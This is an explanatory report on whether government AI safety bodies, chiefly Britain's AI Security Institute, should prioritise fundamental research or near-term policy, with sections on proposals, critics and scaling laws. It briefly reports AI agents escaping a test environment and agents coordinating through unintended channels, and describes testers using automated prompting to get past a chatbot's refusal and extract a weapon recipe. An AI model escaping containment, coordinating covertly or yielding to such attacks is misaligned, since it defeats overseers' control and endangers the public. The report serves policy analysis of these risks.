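# What a government AI safety taskforce should prioritise: fundamental research or near-term policy

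## What a government AI safety taskforce is

A government AI safety taskforce is a publicly funded body that studies the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems for a government. Private companies build these systems. The taskforce's staff test them, research how to make them safe, and advise the ministers who decide what, if anything, to require of the companies. Britain set up the first such body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023, and other governments followed. Official names vary, including "institute", "centre" and "office", so this report uses "taskforce" for all of them. People in and around these bodies have argued from the beginning about how to divide their effort between basic research and measures that can take effect soon.

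### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a medical question or carry out a series of actions on a computer, so even a very strong chess program does not count. The frontier moves quickly, and a model that led the field in 2023 is far behind in 2026. Companies based in the United States and China build most of these models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this puts the developers outside Britain's jurisdiction.

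Developers make models more capable largely by scaling, which means using more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in training. Training changes the parameters until the model predicts its data well, and the average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as computation, data and parameters increase. It is much harder to foresee what a model with a smaller error will be able to do. Nobody can tell from the error whether the next model will be able to find a flaw in a bank's software, for example, which is one reason governments want their own people to examine new models.

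Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and being able to tell whether it does. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show what a failure can look like. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that AI agents, models that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves, had done things their operators had not anticipated. One agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. AISI was one of the organisations that had to report an incident. All of the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Narayan thought existing security measures and proper monitoring would almost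 certainly have prevented them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure ability. AISI has set models a 32-step attack on a corporate network that usually takes a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Others test safeguards. The newspaper also watched AISI staff ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, so they ran a program that sent it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a full recipe. A positive result like this is more informative than a negative one, because when testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, the model may lack it or they may not have found the right way to ask.

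### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British taskforce began with a different purpose. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. "Foundation model" was then the usual term for a general-purpose model that learns from very large data sets. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes a body that would build "sovereign" national capability, so that Britain did not have to rely wholly on others for an important technology, and would help safe and reliable AI to spread through the economy. Ministers intended the money for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, and they expected the first pilots within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did call safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop, but her reason was that the public and businesses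 would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

The emphasis moved to safety within two months. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street, and he later told The New York Times that the pace of development was surprising "even to them". On 18 June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of the AI field since 2018, as chair of the taskforce. He sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a global AI safety summit that Britain was to host later in the year. AI companies had by then promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. That promise probably mattered more than the new wording, since an outsider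 cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. Ministers also wanted the research to inform international "guardrails" such as shared safety standards, so the small team had to both do research and help governments decide on rules.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak announced that the team would become the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The department gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, carrying out foundational safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The institute was no longer responsible for buying AI for public services. Officials included research because they thought there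 might be "fundamental limitations" in how far evaluations can assess risk, and they wanted the institute to take up work that companies and universities could not or would not do. They expected projects of very different lengths, from tools that policymakers could use quickly to exploratory work on safer systems. The remit covered bias, discrimination and effects on democracy as well as weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control.

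The institute lost part of that breadth in February 2025, under a Labour government. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute, and ten days later he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. It gained a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and an instruction to test models wherever they came from. Kyle also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not ignore this, so his letter does not support reading the new name as a retreat from alignment to crime and defence. The institute also continued some work on AI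 and society, and in June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government reused the word "taskforce" for a separate body, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, and set out its plans in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan leads it as minister and attends Cabinet. Its remit is to transform public services, get the public sector to adopt AI and promote growth, so it resembles the body that Sunak announced in April 2023 more closely than AISI does.

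The two organisations are separate but closely linked. Responsibility for AISI moved at the same time to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, where the new taskforce also sits. In September Jade Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. Burnham welcomed this in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By October ministers were saying that the taskforce led their wider work on AI, including resilience against its risks. AISI is therefore closer to the prime minister than it was, and probably more exposed to the daily demands of his office.

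### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI tests frontier models, often before release. It also does its own research, funds outside research, and advises the rest of government. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI influences law indirectly. When ministers said in September that they would consider tighter cyber-security rules for autonomous AI, AISI's role was to supply evidence and technical expertise.

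Regulators typically have legal powers to demand documents from firms, set conditions, fine firms that break them and, in fields such as medicines, keep a product off the market. AISI has none of these powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. If its staff find a dangerous flaw, they tell the company, and the company decides what to do. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems and report back. But developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models.

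Even AISI's chance to test new models depends on goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. In the meantime the British government could only try to persuade, and Narayan described talks with the companies at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York. On the day of his statement, he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no general power to enforce this.

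Ministers have begun to look for firmer powers. In early September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a modest step to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. By contrast, Smith (2026) argues in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refuse, because a developer whose model an energy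 company uses could count as a critical supplier.

If Smith is right about the clause's scope, it could end the purely voluntary system for some developers. It had not done so by 18 November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. These included the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment. The new powers Smith describes would go to the government, and AISI could remain an adviser even if ministers acquire them.

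### Counterparts abroad

Ten other countries have organisations like Britain's AISI, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The United States set up its centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency. The centre has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. Japan's AI Safety Institute is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that offers guidance and does not regulate AI developers. Singapore's institute is a research centre at Nanyang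 Technological University, supported by the country's telecoms and media regulator. Canada's institute belongs to the federal industry department and has no regulatory powers. AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with the Canadian institute in May 2024.

Of these five, only the European office belongs to a regulator. Its staff can use what they learn about a model to enforce the law against the company that made it. In the other four countries, as in Britain, a finding binds nobody until a company, a minister or a legislature acts on it.

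### The choice

Few people can do this work, and AI companies will pay them far more than a government can. AISI has a little over 100 technical specialists. In the autumn of 2026 ministers wanted them to evaluate each new generation of models, help plan for serious harm caused by an AI agent, and supply evidence for new cyber-security rules, all within months. The institute's founders had also asked for research into how to build safer systems and what evaluations can establish, and nobody can say when that research will be finished.

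Fundamental research and near-term policy work need many of the same people. A scientist writing an incident plan can't also be studying whether current alignment methods will still work on much stronger models, but a minister who waits for that answer may face a serious incident with no plan. Money is also limited, and a prime minister can press developers or Parliament on only a few things at once. Every government with such a taskforce has to decide how to divide its experts' time, its money and its political attention between questions that may take years to answer and the measures that ministers want now.

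## The two kinds of work and who has argued for each

### Two definitions and two scales

A fundamental question is one whose answer would hold for many models and many policies, such as whether an alignment method keeps working as models grow stronger. The answer to that question would matter as much for next year's models as for this year's, and officials could use it in a safety standard, a licensing scheme or a treaty. A near-term measure is a rule, standard, duty or government programme that could take effect within about two years, such as a duty on developers to report serious incidents. The two-year limit is arbitrary, but it roughly separates what ministers can put into a bill or budget now from what they can only ask someone to study.

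Fundamental research addresses a question and near-term policy is an action, so they aren't opposite ends of one scale, although people in this debate often talk as if they were. It helps to use two scales. The first is how general a piece of knowledge is. Whether a particular model will give out the recipe for a particular poison is very specific. Why models' refusals fail under pressure, and whether any training method could prevent it, is much more general. The second is how soon anybody uses the knowledge, which can be next week, in ten years or never. General knowledge tends to take longer to get, which is probably why people confuse the two scales. But a very general result can also be used quickly. If researchers showed tomorrow that attackers can always break a whole family of safeguards, governments could stop relying on those safeguards within the month.

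The confusion is older than AI. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, wrote *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which split science into basic and applied and shaped how the American government dealt with scientists for decades. In the usual version of this view, curious scientists make discoveries and other people find uses for them afterwards. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) quotes a 1958 Australian report in which the uses come "often a good deal later".

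The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), rejected this picture. He asked separately whether a researcher wants fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind, which gives a grid with four cells. Niels Bohr, who worked on the structure of the atom, wanted only understanding, while Thomas Edison wanted only useful devices. Louis Pasteur wanted both, and his practical studies laid the foundations of microbiology. Stokes left the fourth cell unnamed but put careful observation there, such as the records of markings and numbers behind a well-known guide to North American birds. Work can also move quickly between cells. An essay on the forum LessWrong, also called *Pasteur's Quadrant*, gives the example of the transistor, which came from research that kept switching between basic and applied problems.

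Klahr, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks most people who cite Stokes misread him. They treat Pasteur's cell as the best one, and some add arrows to the diagram pointing towards it. Stokes drew no arrows there and did not rank the cells. He included a second, less famous diagram in which each kind of research can, over time, lead to more of the same or contribute to the other kinds. Klahr's own examples are solid-state physics, which eventually made mobile phones possible, and Edison's power networks, which raised problems that led to abstract mathematics.

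Almost all alignment research belongs in Pasteur's cell, since people do it because they want safer systems. A taskforce doing basic research has therefore not necessarily lost interest in practical results. But Stokes's second question is about the researcher's motive, so answering it doesn't help a minister who wants to know when the results will arrive. Somebody can have a use firmly in mind and still be fifteen years away from it, so the time scale has to be considered separately.

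### A different dispute from present harms against extinction

People also confuse the choice between fundamental and near-term work with a better-known dispute between those who want governments to concentrate on harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and fraud, and those who worry more that AI could one day cause human extinction. Either concern can call for deep research or quick rules.

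In Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), Andrea Miotti, who worked on policy at the London AI company, proposed that the government prohibit, by default, any training run above a set amount of computation. Parliament could pass such a rule within two years, and its purpose is to prevent human extinction by keeping humans in control of very powerful AI.

Bias raises questions that are about as basic as any in alignment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (2023) that researchers already had many tests for bias, each with its own subtleties and ways of failing. He wanted the taskforce to collect these tests, find out which work, and see whether any were good enough for policymakers to build into regulation. The results would apply to every model. The House of Lords Communications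 and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) says that developers have known for years that they should make their systems explainable and accountable, but that progress is slow because this is particularly hard with language models, which nobody understands well.

Ministers can change which harms a taskforce studies without settling how much of its research should be basic. Peter Kyle did this in 2025 when he dropped bias from AISI's work. If he had mainly wanted faster results, he would have had to make a different cut.

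### Four hard cases

A bioweapons evaluation looks like the easiest of the four to place. Suppose AISI tests whether a new model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The work is specific, because the finding concerns one model and goes out of date when the next one appears, and quick, because the developer may change something within days. It is not a near-term measure, because it obliges nobody to do anything, though ministers could base a measure on it. Clark thought that governments should pick misuse tests where they can judge better than companies, for instance by checking a model's answers against classified information. That is a good reason for a government to do this work itself, but it does not make the finding more general. A team that runs hundreds of such tests is also well placed to study the general question of what a tester may conclude when a test finds nothing. A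 programme of evaluations can therefore contain both kinds of work, and its total budget does not show how much there is of each.

An incident-reporting duty is a near-term measure, because officials can draft one without knowing why incidents happen. Tony Blair and William Hague proposed a modest version in 2023, a database for problems with the safety, fairness, accountability or transparency of AI in the public sector. After a few years, such records may be the best evidence anybody has on how often AI agents escape from test environments or ignore instructions. Researchers could then use them to study fundamental questions, since somebody has to record particular cases carefully before anybody can explain them. It seems best to classify the duty by what it does when it starts and to treat the later research as an added benefit.

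Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Most grants for it pay for fundamental work, because it is more sensible to treat a measure as taking effect when it changes what developers, officials or users do about AI, and a grant does this only once the research has results. Read literally, the definitions would make all research funding a near-term measure, since a grant is a government programme and a government can pay it out within months. A project that uses known methods to find out why one company's model misbehaved last month would not count as fundamental, because it will produce a specific answer, and perhaps a quick one.

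Finally, Coleman and Lawrence argue in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* (2026) that Britain should develop technology for checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement to slow AI development, if the two countries ever make one. Each side would need to know that the other was not secretly training new models or hiding computing power, and Coleman and Lawrence compare the technology to a speed camera. Its purpose is too narrow for it to count as fundamental research, but it is not a near-term measure either, because a treaty may be ten years away or never come. People who think only in terms of basic and applied research could easily overlook this kind of work. The best argument for it is probably that it works as insurance, since negotiators who need the equipment will not want to wait while somebody invents it.

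### Proposals for the first taskforce

Most of the detailed proposals date from summer 2023, when the Foundation Model Taskforce was new and had few settled plans. Clark published his on 5 July, stressed that he was not writing for Anthropic, and invited others to post their own lists. He graded work from P0, without which the taskforce would achieve nothing useful, to P3, which would be nice to have.

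| Rank | Task | Clark's reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Get access to frontier models | Staff need to put their own questions to a model in order to check a company's claims or advise before a release |
| P1 | Test models for misuse and misalignment | Governments have almost no chance of understanding or regulating models they cannot test. Officials also tend to think testing is easy, and a serious attempt would show them how hard it is |
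| P2 | Test models' effects on society, including bias | The work is very important, but universities, think tanks and companies already do it, and the taskforce has no obvious advantage |
| P2 | Develop a science of evaluation | Success depends on access and testing, and outside scientists might do this better if the taskforce published its results |
| P2 | Review the state of the field every six months | Other organisations publish such reviews, and it is hard to show that they change much |
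| P2 | Develop ideas for regulation | A body that can measure a property can propose better rules about it, so testing comes first. Proposals also make enemies |
| P3 | Give grants | Grants easily create a feeling of impact and can waste a great deal of money. The taskforce will see which gaps to fund after it has done the other work |

Most of this order follows from what has to come first and what other people would do anyway. Clark gave little weight to how general the knowledge is or how soon anyone would use it. At P1 he put both tests for misuse, which give specific answers quickly, and tests for alignment, such as whether a model deceives its testers about what it could do. He admitted that this example might turn out to be wrong. At P2 he put both regulation and the science of evaluation. So he doesn't really side with either the people who want more basic research or the people who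 want faster rules.

Clark's plan needed only 15 to 20 people, and he did not think they needed the skills to train models. He guessed that an ordinary online interface would be enough for about 90% of the analysis. AISI is now several times the size of the team he proposed, and access to new models is still its weakest point, as the interruption of September 2026 showed. Clark was probably right to make access the top priority, but a taskforce cannot secure it by hiring good engineers.

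Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and Hague, a former Conservative leader, had published a far larger scheme on 13 June in *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a Tony Blair Institute paper credited to Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues. The paper recommended that the taskforce begin by exploring, because nobody yet knew where it could do most good, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 had known exactly what it was for. The AI taskforce should then take a list of priorities to the prime minister and pursue them at a speed similar to the Vaccine Taskforce's. The paper argued that £100 million was too little, since Google DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year.

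For research, Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. It would develop methods to interpret, control and contain advanced systems, and devise regulation alongside them. It would stay close enough to the frontier to advise governments, for example on whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years. It would also fund alternatives to large language models, in the hope of finding designs that are easier to understand and control. Their conditions, which they called red lines, were enough money to work at the cutting edge, freedom from ordinary civil service procedure, a technical expert in charge, and strong information security. They thought the government should not fund the laboratory at all unless it could provide enough money for the work to matter globally.

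Sentinel's research would be near the top of the scale of generality. Its results would arrive over a long period, starting with tests of current models and leading to a role in international regulation after about five years. Blair and Hague's main argument for combining research with regulation was that AI has no settled theory. Engineers keep finding new abilities in models they have already built, so a regulator has to keep investigating what it regulates. "Regulation is research; research is regulation," they wrote. The slogan goes too far, because a government can require companies to label synthetic video without learning anything new about neural networks. Blair and Hague recommended such labels in the same paper, and they also said that Britain could not wait for the research before regulating. The slogan is more convincing for rules about what the most capable models may do, where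 officials don't yet know what to measure.

Miotti's proposal for Conjecture, published on 21 July, also included an international laboratory. Blair and Hague loosely compared Sentinel to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Miotti wanted a "CERN for AI". Sentinel would work alongside private companies and complement their research, whereas Miotti wanted governments to move research on powerful autonomous systems out of private companies altogether and into a highly secure facility under multinational supervision. Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had earlier described a similar idea as an "island".

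The rest of Miotti's proposal is mostly firm regulatory positions. He wanted the taskforce to announce that no existing evaluation could certify a model as safe, because testers discover only the abilities that their prompts bring out. He also wanted it to audit companies, monitor large training runs and stop a run when the model failed certain tests. He argued that a ban on release would not be enough because the company would still have the trained model. Somebody could steal or leak it, or the company could use it internally or release it in another country.

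The main proposal was two compute thresholds. Training runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would face audits, monitoring and strict reporting. Runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal unless the government relaxed the ban, which it might do given good evidence and credible plans for predicting and controlling what the systems could do. The government could lower both thresholds as better algorithms let developers get more out of the same computation.

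Miotti's rules are near-term measures, since a government could adopt them quickly, but how long they should last depends on fundamental research. Most people who want more research first say that governments should wait for answers before deciding what to restrict. Miotti would restrict first, and learning how to control very capable AI would be a reason to lift the restriction. Anyone who accepts this has to believe that the danger is great enough to justify halting work that might turn out to be harmless, and that computation is a good enough guide to which work is dangerous. His more modest ideas do not require such strong beliefs. One was a voluntary questionnaire asking companies how likely they thought their AI was to cause human extinction. A public dashboard like the one for Covid-19 would show their answers, or that they had not answered. The taskforce could have started this within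 weeks and without any new law.

### Objections to the balance

In *What's the rush* (2023), Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, objected to the whole direction of spending. He wrote in June, just after Hogarth's appointment. The government's March white paper had left the risks of AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. These regulators were short of money, but the new funding went elsewhere: £100 million to the taskforce and £31 million to an academic centre for responsible AI. He also could not tell whether the taskforce was meant to serve national capability or safety research, its two announced purposes. He suspected that the coming summit, and an election after it, explained the hurry.

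Sanchez-Graells saw some value in the research but thought it should not come at the regulators' expense. He was defending guidance from existing regulators to the firms they already supervise, which is specific and quick on the two scales. His objection is useful because Clark, Miotti, Blair and Hague all took for granted that a new central body was the right place for the money. However, he did not estimate what the regulators needed, so it is hard to say how far £100 million would have gone among them. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, took a related line in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). The report made 18 recommendations to the government and the taskforce to strengthen the regulatory framework in the white paper.

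In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which is cross-party, concluded that the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety. By then the government had closed its AI Council, which had advised on the growth and use of AI. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had focused too narrowly on safety and security risks and was neglecting skills and support for industry. Hogarth defended the government's priorities, saying that national security was urgent and had to come before AI's opportunities.

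The committee mainly wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and immediate risks. It thought that over the next three years language models would mostly make existing crimes easier and cheaper, including cyber-attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse imagery and disinformation. It expected the harm to be minor to moderate, which on the government's scale means no more than 200 deaths from a given event. It thought a catastrophe with more than 1,000 deaths was unlikely in that time but did not rule one out. The UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), a short summary for the public, says "A robot apocalypse is not likely." The committee thought existential risk must not distract ministers from more immediate work.

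The Lords committee recommended both fundamental research and near-term policy. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told them that no agreed warning signs existed for an AI catastrophe, as they do for a pandemic. The committee therefore asked the AI Safety Institute to assess the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the signs that would give warning. This is a general question, but the committee wanted the assessment published "as an immediate priority". It also asked for ways to encourage systems that are safe by design. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued that companies were building models first and trying to make them safe later, which in his view does not work. Among quicker measures, the committee wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, and it said it was naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

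The committee's requests have held up better than its forecasts. It heard in 2023 that language models made hackers more efficient but not much more capable, and AISI's corporate-network test has since shown that view to be out of date. Russell had said that the models of the time could not make and carry out long-term plans, and the agent incidents of summer 2026 show how much that has changed. These developments make the committee's request for warning signs look well judged and weaken its case for leaving catastrophic risk until later, though they do not establish that existential risk is high.

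### Leverage and binding rules in 2026

The proposals of 2026 come from a different political situation. Callum Coleman, who works in public affairs at the University of Oxford, and Ed Lawrence, a former special adviser at the Treasury, report that in June the American government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and British users lost access for three weeks. Their advice to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce has a single aim, which is to give Britain enough leverage to guarantee its long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament.

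Most of their plan concerns infrastructure. The taskforce would offer American companies good terms for data centres in Britain in exchange for guaranteed access to their models, and would ensure that Britain controlled enough computing power to keep critical services running if that access stopped. But they call safety expertise Britain's main source of leverage. Besides the technology for verifying a treaty, they want AISI to expand its biology laboratory, because governments and companies everywhere need to understand how AI affects the risk of biological attack, and China and the United States both take that risk seriously.

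Coleman and Lawrence would choose projects by whether other countries would need what Britain can do, rather than by whether the knowledge is general or specific, or the results quick or slow. This gives a taskforce a clear rule, but the evidence for it is mixed. They say AISI's skill earned it access to Mythos before release, but the June controls then cut it off along with everyone else. They conclude that Britain needs more leverage, while a sceptic could equally conclude that expertise counts for little once Washington has made a decision. The rule would also favour research that is valuable to foreign governments over research that matters mostly at home, such as whether an AI system treats benefit claimants fairly. It is in some tension, too, with the advice of Blair and Hague, who also admire the Vaccine Taskforce but warned in 2023 that fixing a precise mission too early would build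 current assumptions into the taskforce. Three years later that danger is smaller, but it remains because the field changes so fast.

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), Oli Ritchie made the more conventional proposal that the government keep its 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ritchie co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation and writes as a Labour supporter. Under the proposal, companies would have to test models before release, identify and manage the risks, and tell the government how they had done so. Most of them had already promised to do this in voluntary commitments at Seoul. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the requirements.

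He first argues that regulating developers is more efficient. If a model needs to resist attempts to break its safeguards, the government can require this once from the company that built it, or thousands of times from businesses that use it and cannot fix it. He adds that only developers can prevent some harms, from chatbots starting sexual conversations with children to models escaping human control. One rule would therefore address the concerns of both those who worry about present harms and those who worry about extinction. He also argues that AISI is not enough to protect the country, because it can warn of dangers but not stop them.

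Ritchie works hardest to answer the objection that banning an American model in Britain would not keep out a virus designed with it. Britain might then be better off with access to the same model, to help find a cure. He accepts part of this, but replies that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one, so access may not help much and could give the model to attackers at home. He says national rules work perfectly well for less extreme harms.

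Ritchie has proposed the clearest near-term measure since 2023, and much of it needs no new science because companies have already agreed to the substance. It becomes harder to apply when the regulator has to decide whether a model has passed. If Miotti was right that no evaluation could certify a model as safe, a compulsory test can catch some dangerous models but cannot clear the rest. A regulator could still require the test, as long as nobody treated a pass as a guarantee of safety. Ministers had not reached that decision by October, when Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how strict its rules should be and which risks they should cover.

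## Fundamental questions about scaling

Ministers deciding how strict a rule should be need some idea of how capable models will be when it takes effect. They also need to know what makes models improve, because a government can restrict the supply of chips much more easily than the spread of ideas. It would help them most to know, before anyone trains a model, whether it will have a particular dangerous ability.

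### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Each time, it gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its error on that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The error is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p shrinks. Researchers call the average error over many tokens the loss. A scaling law is a formula for the loss that they fit to the results of many training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

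L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because most sentences can continue in more than one way and so can't be predicted perfectly. A and B set the size of the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

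The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

At a loss of 1.94, a model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice between seven equally likely tokens, because e^1.94 is about 7. Halving the parameter penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

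In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published values fitted it badly. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the result from the original fit. But the part of the loss attributed to limited data falls from 0.163 in the original fit to 0.075 in the corrected one, which roughly halves the estimate of how much more data could ever reduce the loss. A scaling law that fits existing models well can therefore still produce badly wrong forecasts for the next few years.

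Both sets of numbers are now out of date because developers have changed their data, designs and training methods, but the general approach has lasted. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

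### Why the loss does not show which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is relevant to a given danger. Abilities also tend to depend on getting many things right in a row. If an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the attack in about 11% of attempts. A slightly better model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60%. A gradual improvement at each step has made an unlikely attack likely. To foresee this, a forecaster would have to know which steps matter and how skill at each one depends on the loss, and the scaling law doesn't include this information.

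In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At about 0.76, a model started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The test data came from OpenAI's own code, so these figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki now expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but a minister would still need to know whether they included designing a virus.

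Pretraining loss also misses any capability a model gains after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as programming or solving science problems, and the training rewards successful attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference in scores. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. An official who tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress over those years.

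This matters for policy because Pachocki also suggested that companies adopt common limits on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tested how much such a limit might slow progress, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on a capability index still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the pace, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models. Anthropic has also warned that a cap would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

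### How fast models are improving

Since loss is an incomplete guide, most people who track progress use test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's attempt to put scores from many benchmarks on one scale, is probably the most widely used summary. Epoch AI reported that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record.

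The trend became steeper in 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Epoch AI checked this on four measures of capability and found no acceleration on one of them, a set of programming problems that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. If so, models improve fastest at whatever their developers train them to do, and a government that relies on a single index can overestimate or underestimate their progress.

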